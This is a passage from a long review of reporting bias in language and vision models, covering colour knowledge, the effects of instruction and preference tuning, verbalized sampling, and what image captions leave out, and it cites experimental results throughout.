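Colours that don't follow from an object's kind or purpose show a different pattern. In earlier research that Hauptman and colleagues cite, every sighted participant but only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white. However, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, though they didn't use colour when sorting them. GPT-4 gives the right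 colour even for aardvarks (brown) and axolotls (pink), but frequent phrases such as "green banana" sometimes mislead smaller language models.

GPT-4 therefore seems to have learned more arbitrary colours from language than many blind adults have. It is hard to see how it could have inferred that axolotls are pink, so the fact was probably in its training text. Large models are trained on far more text than anyone could read or hear in a lifetime, so gaps in blind people's knowledge of colour are poor evidence of what text leaves out. Those gaps reflect more how much of the information reaches each person and how much that person remembers.

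### Text that states the obvious

The simplest explanation for how models know ordinary colours is that somebody wrote them down. People state obvious facts to those who may not know them. Kelli, a blind four-year-old in research that Kim and colleagues cite, knew that milk is white, that grass is green and that her dog was golden. She could hardly have worked these out, so someone must have told her. Most blind adults agree that school buses are yellow, and Hauptman and colleagues say people can learn this only if someone states it explicitly.

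Textbooks, picture books and dictionaries are written for readers who need the facts that other text leaves unsaid, so reporting bias should be weaker there. Hand-made lists go further in recording these facts. Gordon and Van Durme mention WordNet, a database of word meanings, and Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense in a form computers can use. Both include the body parts that ordinary text neglects. But such lists can be skewed in other ways. Cyc once inferred that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because its records included only famous people from that time.

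Language models can themselves produce text that states the obvious. Hauptman and colleagues used a description by GPT-4 as an example of explicit writing. It begins by explaining that Skittles are small, round candies with a smooth coating, which few people would write to a friend. If training text includes more such writing, newer models will be trained on more explicit statements of ordinary facts, along with any mistakes the older models made.

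A few plain statements could make a difference. In the banana example, adding 12 sentences stating that bananas are yellow to the original 1,000 mentions would raise yellow from 31% to 51% of the named colours. Raising it to 90% would take 171 sentences. A language model might need fewer, because it predicts words in context. A handful of sentences that begin "most bananas are" could determine how it completes that phrase, even if shopping blogs often mention green bananas.

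The subtitle count by Ostarek and colleagues gives one indication of how often people make explicit statements such as "crows are black". The count includes these statements, yet typical colours made up only a quarter of the total. But characters in films seldom explain what colour a crow is, so the share could be much higher in textbooks and children's books.

A model that relied on plain statements such as "bananas are yellow" should name the usual colour correctly but underestimate the exceptions, because such statements leave out green bananas. PaLM's success at naming usual colours fits this explanation as well as it fits learning from indirect evidence. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by removing every plain statement of an object's colour from a body of text and training a new model on the rest. If that model still put yellow first for bananas, it must have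 inferred the colour from what writers took for granted.

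## Does training on instructions and human preferences correct the skew?

People write example answers for instruction tuning and choose between answers for preference training. They know that everyone breathes and hardly anyone commits murder, so they could supply some of what text leaves out. So far, researchers have mostly found that this training changes how models answer, with few signs that it improves their knowledge of how common things are.

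Further training may draw out information a model has already learned, which is easy to mistake for teaching it something new. For example, a model may have learned that people blink thousands of times a day and still give "blinking" a very low probability after "The person is", because people rarely write that. If further training then led the model to answer "How often do people blink?" correctly, it would be using what it had already learned about blinking.

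### Why a question can get a better answer

Answering a question about how common something is draws on a different kind of text than writing an ordinary sentence. Novels hardly ever mention blinking, but a web page about dry eyes may well give the number of blinks per minute. A model that has learned from a few such pages can answer correctly even if other writers rarely mention blinking. This may partly explain why Plečko and colleagues got better scores when they asked models to state a probability.

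Asking a model how often something happens works only if somebody has written down the figure, or something from which the model can work it out, and hardly anyone records how often people scratch an elbow. The model also has to understand the question and put its answer in the requested form. Text frequency can still affect the answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models lean toward popular wrong options in multiple-choice questions, whether researchers score only the letter of an answer or its full wording.

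### Sentence scores before and after tuning

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion parameters. They thought tuning might help, because reporting bias could affect base models more. They used the sentence pairs and the scoring method from *Event knowledge in large language models*, with pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and its reversal. These are the proportions correct:

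| | Possible or impossible (swap) | Likely or unlikely (swap) | Likely or unlikely (new object) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Mistral, base | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Mistral, tuned | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Falcon, base | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Falcon, tuned | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| MPT, base | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MPT, tuned | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Tuning brought no general benefit. Mistral's fall from 0.82 to 0.73 is the largest change and the hardest to attribute to chance. Falcon's fall on impossible events and Mistral's small gain on new objects are also statistically significant at the usual threshold, but with nine comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

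Much of the drop in performance on unlikely swaps came from active-voice sentences. The tuned models did relatively better on passive versions, such as "The boy was tutored by the nanny". Tuning probably made the scores depend more on how a sentence is worded. If it had instead erased what the models had learned about nannies and boys, performance should have dropped equally on both versions.

Kauf and colleagues also scored single words. For example, they checked whether "beak" is more probable after "The bird had a little" than after "The girl had a little". Tuning raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.97 for Mistral and from 0.96 to 0.98 for Falcon, but lowered it from 0.96 to 0.94 for MPT.

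None of this measures reporting bias directly. Both sentences in a swapped pair use the same words and describe events that few people would bother to report, so a model that greatly overestimated the frequency of murder relative to breathing could still get every pair right. A more direct test would repeat Shwartz and Choi's action experiment on the base and tuned versions of the same model.

### Asking the same models in words

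The researchers also put the question to the models in four ways. These are the results for Mistral on the unlikely swaps:

| Method | Base | Tuned | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence log probability | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Yes or no, after a definition of "plausible" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
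| Yes or no, without a definition | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The tuned Mistral did best when it could compare the two sentences, scoring 0.84, about the same as the base model's 0.82 from log probabilities. Tuning seems to have taught it to answer the question, since the base model's scores already contained about as much information on which events are likely. Even so, a small change of wording could lower the tuned model's score to chance.

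Falcon and MPT did no better than guessing with any of the four prompts, before or after tuning. Their log probabilities were right for at least 71% of pairs in every set, so they had learned much that they couldn't express in their answers. Current models follow such instructions far more reliably than 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so this failure is a poor guide to how current models behave. Still, it shows that a wrong answer can come from misunderstanding the question as well as from a skewed picture of the world.

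### How things are and how they ought to be

Even a model that understands the question may be prone to a different error. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 three questions about each of several everyday quantities. For television, they asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind, which they call a sample. They asked each question ten times and got consistent answers for 36 quantities.

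The table below shows some of the averaged answers. The last column gives people's estimates of the average, from an earlier study by Bear and colleagues.

| Quantity | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's ideal | GPT-4's sample | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 3.36 | 1.85 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Hours of sleep a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 6.69 |
| Calories a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 2,226 |
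| Phone checks a day | 79.35 | 22.24 | 3.6 | 28.57 |
| Students cheating on an exam | 67.3% | 0 | 3.35% | 33% |
| People in a city driving drunk | 1.38% | 0 | 2.6% | 11.3% |

In 24 of the 36 categories, the sample fell on the ideal side of the model's own average (p = 0.033). Sivaprasad and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards what the model treats as good.

The samples make that hard to accept. The sample for daily calories is 3.7, which is implausible, and most of the samples are close to 3 whatever the question. A program that always answered "3" would fall on the ideal side of the average in 26 of the 36 categories, more often than GPT-4 did, because most of the quantities are bad things with averages above 3. The sample for sleep falls on the other side, at 3.2 hours, far below both the average and the ideal. The p-value also comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would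 give about 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A second experiment is better evidence. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of a hundred people, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. Some prompts said that glubbing was healthy and gave higher grades to longer hours. Others said it was unhealthy and gave higher grades to shorter hours. GPT-4's first number averaged 46.7 when longer hours were graded higher and 36.5 when shorter hours were. With no grades, its samples matched its stated averages, and random grades produced no significant shift.

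GPT-4's stated averages stayed close to the true average whether the hobby was good or bad, so the pull affected the number it picked but not its estimate of the average.

Reporting bias makes murders and plane crashes look more common than they are, while this pull towards the ideal would push estimates of them down towards zero. For bad events, the two errors could partly cancel, so a model could look accurate despite having both biases.

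The experiments also can't show that instruction or preference training caused the pull, because they did not include a base model. People show a similar pull in the studies by Bear and colleagues, so GPT-4 may have learned it from ordinary text.

GPT-4's stated averages are more relevant to reporting bias than its samples, and they don't consistently lean towards the dramatic. GPT-4 gave higher estimates than people did for exam cheating and bullying, but much lower ones for drunk driving and international conflicts. People's estimates may also be wrong, and Sivaprasad and colleagues did not check either set against official statistics. That would be difficult because the questions don't name a country or a year. GPT-4's estimate that 20% of adults smoke could be about right in one country and far too high in another.

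### Why preference training favours familiar text

Preference training brings in another human tendency. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers favour familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They describe the reward that such training teaches a model to seek as

$$R(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log p(y) + \text{noise}$$

where $y$ is a response to a given prompt, $q(y)$ is how good the response really is, and $p(y)$ is the probability a base model gives it. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters reward predictable text for being predictable.

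To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then measured the probability that two large base models assigned to each response. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other. As a response's advantage in probability went from one standard deviation below the average to one above, its chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points, from roughly 41% to 59%.

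Two equally correct responses can still differ in other ways. Clear writing is often predictable and helps readers, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect quality. In four other collections, raters preferred the more probable response 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but those comparisons didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one collection.

A model trained on this reward ends up with

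$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model, and $\gamma$ equals $1 + \alpha/\beta$. When several responses are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them, and only the power $\gamma$ matters. Because $\gamma$ is above 1, it makes probable responses more probable and improbable ones rarer.

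The bananas show what this could do to a skewed model. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 2 and that raters don't mind which colour a story mentions. A base model that had copied the text's 31% yellow would fall to 17%, amplifying the bias. One at 60% would rise to 69%, and one with the correct 90% would overshoot to 99%. The training pushes each model further towards the colour it already favours. (The choice of 2 is only for illustration. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token, meaning per word or piece of a word, so their figures don't fit directly into the formula.)

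Raters can correct the skew if they notice it. When a model is asked what colour most bananas are, raters would prefer the answer "yellow". With the 31% model, this preference would put yellow first once the difference in $q$ between the two answers exceeded 1.6 times $\beta$. But raters would not mark down a story for mentioning a green banana, so preference training is better suited to correcting statements about what is usual than to correcting which things a model mentions.

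### How much variety is lost, and when

Favouring probable responses should make a model's writing less varied, and Zhang and colleagues found such a drop when they measured how much a model's poems on the same prompt differed in meaning. The 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 scored 45.4%. The Tulu 3 models built on it scored 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training.

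More than two-thirds of the loss came before any preference training, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain that part. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) attributes part of the problem to the fixed templates that mark whose turn it is in a chat. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work that found the largest loss at instruction tuning for some model families and at preference training for others.

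Skobelev and colleagues also show that further training need not reduce variety. They trained four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys, including the US General Social Survey. Before this training, for three of the four models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people. After training on enough survey answers, all four models came close to the human rate. This rate measures how varied the answers are, but it can't confirm that the answers common among people are also common in the model. Survey data roughly reflects how common each answer is among people, unlike ordinary examples of good answers, so it would be a sensible place to start if developers wanted to correct frequencies by further training.

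### Familiar words for unusual events

A preference for typical text does not necessarily cancel a bias towards unusual events, because $\alpha$ measures how typical the text is, and a typical sentence can describe a rare event. For example, "The plane crashed into the mountain" is a familiar kind of sentence, while few people write "The plane landed and everyone got off", even though it describes something far more common.

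Some of the stories that Zhang and colleagues print are predictable but describe unlikely events. Given the opening "He was still in the building", a model wrote three detective stories, two of them set in an old warehouse, though most people who are still in a building are working late. Given "Without a goodbye", the model had a woman named Elara vanish from her bed every time. Raters who like familiar text would have little reason to mark these stories down.

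The researchers' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask a model for several responses together with their probabilities. When asked to name a US state, one answer at a time, models repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for every possible answer with its probability, its answers closely matched how often each state appears in the RedPajama text collection, with a KL divergence of only 0.12. Over 40 questions of this kind, the average divergence between models' answers and RedPajama fell from 14.4 to 3.5. Simply asking for a list lowered it to 4.3, so most of the gain came from asking for many answers at once.

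Recovering the proportions found in training text improves creative writing, but it is a concern for reporting bias because the model recovers the skew in those proportions too. Zhang and colleagues used text frequency as the target and did not compare the model's answers with real-world frequencies.

The true frequencies were certain in one test, which asked models to roll a fair die. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered 4. On average across models, single answers had a KL divergence of 0.926 from equal shares, compared with 0.027 for answers given with probabilities. The models had surely learned that the six faces are equally likely, since any introduction to probability states it, but their single answers didn't reflect this. Blinking and breathing are harder cases because text seldom states their frequency so plainly.

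*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that when models judge writing rather than produce it, the same training barely shifts their preferences towards predictable text.

### Vivid examples in the prompt

People judge an event to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. Psychologists call this error the availability heuristic, and it resembles reporting bias. For example, someone who has read many reports of plane crashes may overestimate the danger of flying. Despite the resemblance, recent tests of this heuristic in language models do not measure reporting bias.

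Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 human biases in business decisions. For availability, they asked a model how probable an outcome was, then asked again with a recent example of that outcome in the prompt. If $a_1$ is the answer with the example and $a_2$ the answer without it, the score is

$$m = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

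GPT-4o averaged 0.13, about what a rise from 50% to 57% would give. Some rise may be reasonable, since a recent example is evidence that the outcome happens.

The subtraction removes from the score any skew the model learned from its training text. A model that put the chance of some disaster at 40%, when the true figure was 1%, would score zero as long as the example didn't change its answer. The test can't detect such an error because it doesn't compare the model's answers with true figures.

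Some prompts in *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) remind the model that vivid or recent events feel more frequent than they are. But the researchers score the tests containing these prompts by whether a model's choice changes with the order of the options, so the results include no estimates of frequency. The paper also cites a finding that instruction tuning amplifies certain human-like biases, which is a reason not to assume that tuning makes judgments more accurate.

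A test for skew from training text would leave out the example and compare the model's estimates with measured frequencies. Causes of death would suit it well because Our World in Data has data on both deaths and news coverage. If a model overestimated homicide and terrorism and underestimated heart disease, its errors would follow the coverage. Asking a base model and its tuned version the same questions would show whether further training had reduced those errors.

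## Does training on images correct the skew?

A photograph of a banana shows its colour whether or not anyone mentions it, so a multimodal model can learn the usual colours of objects from a source that doesn't depend on what people choose to write. Researchers have found that training on images improves models' knowledge of these colours, though part of the improvement comes from the captions. Images do much less to correct models' misjudgments of how common events are, because people choose what to photograph much as they choose what to write about.

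### Reading colours out of CLIP

Paik and colleagues, who collected people's colour ratings for CoDa, chose colour partly because a model with access to images should be able to learn it. They tested this with CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation. CLIP's training, called *contrastive* training, moves the representations of an image and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The text network can run on its own, so the researchers could give CLIP the words "A photo of an apple" without a photo.

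CLIP doesn't predict words and can't fill in a blank. The researchers instead trained a small extra network to turn each model's representation of an object into shares for the eleven colours, leaving the model itself unchanged. This network learned from people's ratings of up to 311 objects, and the researchers then tested it on other objects. Agreement here is the average of the Spearman and Kendall correlations with people's ratings, multiplied by 100:

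| | Agreement, 13 training objects | Agreement, 311 training objects | Jensen–Shannon divergence, 311 training objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40.7 | 54.0 | 0.137 |
| RoBERTa | 42.7 | 54.9 | 0.123 |
| CLIP | 45.5 | 63.9 | 0.065 |

With 311 objects, CLIP scored nine points higher than RoBERTa and diverged about half as much from people's ratings. CLIP needed 165 objects to reach the researchers' accuracy target, which neither text-only model reached with all 311.

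All three models got the same help from human ratings, so the comparison between them is fair. But the test can't show whether CLIP overcame the reporting bias in text, because the book counts got no such help. Even GPT-2 scored higher than the book counts, which scored about 40. CLIP also learned from captions, while the other two models learned from books, web pages and similar text, so its lead might come from the captions rather than the images.

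### Images or captions?

In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these two explanations. They built ViComTe, a set of tests on objects' colour, shape, material and size, and on which objects appear together. Most of the answers come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people labelled the objects and their attributes. For size, they sorted nouns by hand into five classes, from tiny (a pill) to huge (a mountain).

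Labels on photographs in Visual Genome matched people's ratings far more closely than text did. For the objects that also appear in CoDa, the labels' colour rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's, compared with 0.33 for Wikipedia's. The most common colour for a penguin in Wikipedia is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. The photographs are also unrepresentative in places. Most of the mice in Visual Genome are computer mice, so the most common colour for a mouse is black.

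The researchers then compared BERT with Oscar, a model with BERT's design that learned from captioned images. Both models received only text in the test. The researchers used handwritten sentences, then prompts that a program had tuned on the answers for 80% of the objects. These are the percentages of remaining objects for which the smaller version of each model gave the most common answer:

| | BERT, handwritten | Oscar, handwritten | BERT, tuned | Oscar, tuned |
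|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11.7 | 24.0 | 47.4 | 67.9 |
| Shape | 6.7 | 53.0 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Material | 30.0 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 66.2 |

Tuning the prompts cut Oscar's lead over BERT on shape from 46 points to 5, so most of that lead came from handling the handwritten prompts better. On colour and material, the lead grew to about 21 points, which is better evidence that Oscar had learned more. On size, the two models did about equally well with handwritten prompts (80.0% for BERT and 79.5% for Oscar on which things are larger), possibly because a pill can look as large as a mountain in a photograph.

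Oscar's training data included Visual Genome, the source of most of the answers, which gave it an unfair advantage. CLIP did not have this advantage, but a simple classifier trained on its representations still identified the right colour for 63.8% of objects, compared with 63.1% using Oscar's representations and 51.4% using BERT's.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that larger models do no better, but their results are mixed. With handwritten sentences, the larger BERT named the right colour 30.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for the smaller BERT. The larger Oscar did worse than the smaller one, at 17.1% compared with 24.0%.

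The most informative control is CaptionBERT, which has BERT's design but was trained on Oscar's captions without the images. Its colour rankings matched people's better than BERT's did, so part of Oscar's gain over BERT comes from the kind of text it was trained on. Oscar's rankings matched people's better still, so the images probably helped too.

None of this training removed the skew. Every model's colour rankings, including those of the image-trained models, matched Wikipedia more closely than people's ratings. The gap was widest for BERT. All of these models fail the stricter test that Liu and colleagues later applied to PaLM, which requires a model to be closer to people than to text.

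### Green bananas in two billion captions

Captions could have helped CaptionBERT by stating ordinary colours more often than other text does. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) checked whether this could also explain the success of OpenCLIP, a public reconstruction of CLIP. The version tested was trained on LAION, a large collection of web images and captions, so the researchers could count colours in the model's own training text. The tests of RoBERTa and PaLM did not include a comparison with those models' training text.

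In 2.33 billion English captions, the colour that most often comes directly before "banana" is green. Before "swan" it is black, and before "soil" it is red. The researchers used two lists of things with a typical colour, one of about fifty everyday words and one of fifteen fruits and vegetables. To test OpenCLIP, they put each colour into a sentence about the object and chose the one that changed the model's representation of the sentence least. BERT filled in a blank, which suits it better. These are the percentages correct:

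| | Everyday words | Fruits and vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Colour counts in the captions | 54.9 | 71.4 |
| BERT, larger version | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| CLIP | 84.3 | 80.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.1 | 80.0 |

For everyday words, OpenCLIP clearly overcame the skew in its captions. The evidence from fruits and vegetables is weak, because a nine-point lead on such a short list amounts to one or two items. The models' scores also come from whichever sentence worked best. Averaged over all the sentences, OpenCLIP scored 77% on everyday words, still well above the counts, but only 66% on fruits and vegetables, slightly below them.

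CLIP and OpenCLIP outperformed BERT only on things people can see, including shapes, where OpenCLIP scored 85% and the larger BERT 59%. They did much worse at restoring a missing verb in a sentence from a children's book. With ten verbs to choose from, BERT got about 90% right, CLIP 13% and OpenCLIP 21%.

Alper and colleagues conclude that the models' success can't be due mainly to captions having less reporting bias. This is a reasonable conclusion from the counts, but a model can learn more from text than how often words appear near each other, as PaLM's results on CoDa suggest. A text-only model trained on the same two billion captions would be a better control. CaptionBERT is the nearest equivalent, but its captions came from a much smaller collection.

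### Colours without any text

Models that never learned from captions avoid the problem entirely. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* includes tests of DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The researchers turned pictures of 708 kinds of object grey and evened out their brightness. They then trained a simple classifier to predict each object's usual colour from DINOv2's representation of the grey picture, and tested it on kinds of object it had not been trained on. To succeed, the classifier had to find something common to DINOv2's representations of grey bananas, lemons and daffodils.

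The classifier was right for 43.8% of objects, compared with 41.5% in the same test on CLIP. Always choosing the most common colour would have scored 14%. Accuracy rose with the size of DINOv2, from 41.8% at 22 million parameters to 48.0% at 1.1 billion. Grey pictures still show texture and material, which may explain some of the accuracy. But DINOv2 can't have learned objects' usual colours from text, so a model can learn something about them from images alone.

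Multimodal chat models don't always give an object's typical colour when asked, even if their internal representations contain that information. The researchers showed three of these models the grey pictures and asked for each object's typical colour in the real world. A classifier using PaliGemma's internal representations was 43.2% accurate, but the model's written answers were only 4.1% accurate. For Molmo, the figures were 42.7% and 44.5%. A poor answer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, as was also true of PaLM before it was given a worked example.

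### From images to answers about text

People who ask a chatbot how common something is usually don't attach a picture, so image training will help most if it changes how the model handles text alone. CLIP's text network was trained with images from the start, but developers typically build multimodal chat models by taking a finished language model and training it further to answer questions about pictures.

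Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, tested whether this later training carries over to text. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums from lists of line coordinates, and asked models how many of each shape a program would draw. Multimodal versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral did well when shown the finished picture. Given only the program, they did about as badly as the text-only models they were built from. Their internal representations of the programs also contained no more information about the shapes than those of the text-only models.

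Singh and colleagues taught a model this skill by training it to predict, from the program alone, the representation it would have had with the picture. The model then counted shapes from text more accurately, although this training included no questions about shapes.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found a case where ordinary image training carried over to text. In a small controlled experiment, this training raised a model's score from 37.2% to 69.5% on a text-only task of finding items in a description. The text-only model had relied on the order of the items. Images have no fixed order, so training on them forced the model to use a better method. However, the experiment did not test what models know about ordinary objects.

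*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models trained on language alone had poor knowledge of what people perceive through the senses, and linked GPT-4's improvement to training on images. But GPT-4 differed from earlier models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images.

### What people leave out of captions

Colour is relatively easy to learn from images. Kamath and colleagues studied four kinds of information that are harder to learn from captioned images: where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what comes before or after.

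Grice's maxims explain why people leave negations, exact counts and spatial relations out of captions. People don't normally write "there are no parrots" under a photograph of a dog and a cat. Writing "a group of cats" takes less effort than counting six, and few readers care about the exact number. "Left of" is ambiguous because it could mean the viewer's left or the cat's.

The researchers searched LAION's captions for phrases such as "left of" and "before", then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because many have nothing to do with the picture ("jeans under $25"). They estimate that 0.1% of captions actually describe a spatial relation, 0.1% use negation, 0.2% describe a relation in time and 1.7% give a number of objects, while the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

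In two billion captions, 0.1% is still about two million examples, but contrastive training does little to make a model learn from them. If a caption mentions a cat to the left of a dog, the model can usually match it to the correct image from the cat and the dog alone. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that failures on negation come from how models compare images with text, not only from scarce data.

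These omissions also do a different kind of harm from the ones in earlier sections. A model that seldom gets a useful example of "left of" may not learn what the phrase means, whereas a model trained on too many mentions of green bananas misjudges how common they are.

### Asking people to state the obvious

If people omit this information only because nobody needs it, they should include it when asked. The researchers had workers caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Under the instructions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned photographs, 2 captions contained a negation and 2 contained a relation in time. When the researchers explicitly asked for all four kinds of information, the counts rose to 52 and 44.

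COCO's instructions tell workers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, so part of the rise in relations in time could come from lifting that ban. But two other sets of instructions, which asked for counts and positions, produced only 0 and 1 captions with such relations. Workers mostly added what the instructions asked for. In a further test, requiring at least 50 words roughly doubled the share of captions with positions and counts but produced no negations or relations in time.

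This is strong evidence that people can supply the missing information and normally choose not to. To test whether supplying it would fix the models, the researchers further trained LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model with 13 billion parameters, on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its accuracy on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of training with only 6.9% counting examples raised it to 50.7%.

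The extra counting examples therefore account for about 3.7 points, or 19 of the test's 507 questions, so chance could explain some of the difference. They also came from an existing set of counting questions, not from captions written under the new instructions. The experiment shows that practice in counting helps somewhat, but people score 100%. Training a model from scratch on fuller captions would be a much better test, but the researchers didn't have the resources.

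Captions written by a language model have the same problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data and was instructed to include counts and relative positions. The researchers estimate that only 4.7% of the data correctly describes a visible position, and they found cases where GPT-4 confused left and right.

### Can scale make up for missing captions?

Kamath and colleagues tested their claim that more captions won't help by comparing 32 versions of OpenCLIP, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion captioned images. Scaling up did not improve performance on spatial or temporal relations, and it improved performance on negation very little. It did help with counting, the most common of the four in captions, but at that rate of improvement, matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

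The results for other kinds of model look quite different. In each test, a model had to choose the right description of a picture:

| Percentage correct | Spatial | Negation | Counting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP, smallest version | 30.6 | 11.5 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP, a much larger version | 26.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6 | 33.4 | 47.3 | 72.5 |
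| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 61.7 | 28.4 | 48.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 98.3 | 56.1 | 85.8 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 22.2 | 90.9 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 97.0 |

OpenCLIP does worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not". Each of the four captions in this test denies that the object has some attribute, and the three wrong captions deny attributes it does have. A model that ignores "not" will therefore choose a wrong caption whenever it recognises the object's real attributes.

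GPT-4o scored above 90% on three of the four skills, so reporting bias in captions doesn't permanently prevent models from learning them. Greater size even seems to have helped LLaVA-1.5 with spatial relations. The claim that scale can't help is well supported only for contrastive models trained on web captions, and the researchers note that such trends may not hold at much larger scales.

Size alone can't explain the good results either. Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on spatial relations and scored more than twice as high on negation. Its developers, like those of the closed models, may have added training data designed to teach these skills, which would support the researchers' view that data matters more than scale. The companies haven't published enough about their data to show whether they added such data.

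The newest models in this comparison date from 2024, and no one seems to have published results on the same four tests for models from 2026. *Learning to Detect Cross-Modal Negation* (2026) and *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) still describe negation as a weakness, but the second paper's examples of chat models are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The best recent evidence is about counting. In the CounterCount tests, current models did far worse on altered pictures than on ordinary ones, so some of their success at counting may come from having learned the usual number.

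### What people don't photograph

A photograph shows the colour of everything in it, including the bananas in the background that the photographer never thought about. But it exists only because somebody decided to take it. For colours, that decision does little damage. In the earlier banana example, 90% of bananas were yellow, but yellow made up only 31% of the colours named. Suppose that photographers also prefer the unusual, and are twice as likely to photograph a green banana as a yellow one. Yellow's share of the photographs is then

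$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2} = 82\%$$

which is much closer to the truth than the text is.

The photographer's choice of what to capture matters far more with events. People hire photographers for weddings and hardly ever take pictures of someone asleep. Everyone in a wedding photograph is breathing, but a still image doesn't show it. People blink thousands of times a day but tend to delete pictures that show them mid-blink. A model that estimated the frequency of events from photographs could therefore make many of the same mistakes as one that relied on text.

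Image collections have reporting bias too, according to *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), because people usually choose striking images for publications and online libraries. The source of the images also skews a collection. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found that a collection drawn from the photo-sharing site Flickr leans heavily towards outdoor scenes and people interacting.

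Of these experiments, ViComTe's test of which objects appear together comes closest to measuring how often things happen. With tuned prompts, Oscar's rankings had an average correlation of 12.7 (out of 100) with the photographs, barely above BERT's 11.3. Even a perfect score would have meant matching what people photograph, which isn't necessarily what they encounter.

Video can show breathing and blinking, but people still choose when to record. *The visual experience dataset* (Greene, Balas and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 240 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 56 people, an attempt to get closer to what people actually see. The recordings cover 12 of the 16 main categories in the American Time Use Survey, including household chores, work and eating. But the participants chose what to record. Of the 629 sessions the researchers classified by activity level, 407 show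 people on the move, such as walking, jogging or skateboarding, and only 222 show them sitting still or doing something similarly quiet.

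## How could a misjudged frequency become a wrong reward?

A model that overestimates how common burst pipes are will give a wrong answer when someone asks about them. If developers use the same model to train a household robot, the robot could also learn to shut off the water whenever it finds a puddle. Whether this happens depends on how the model supplies the training signal and how serious each kind of mistake is.

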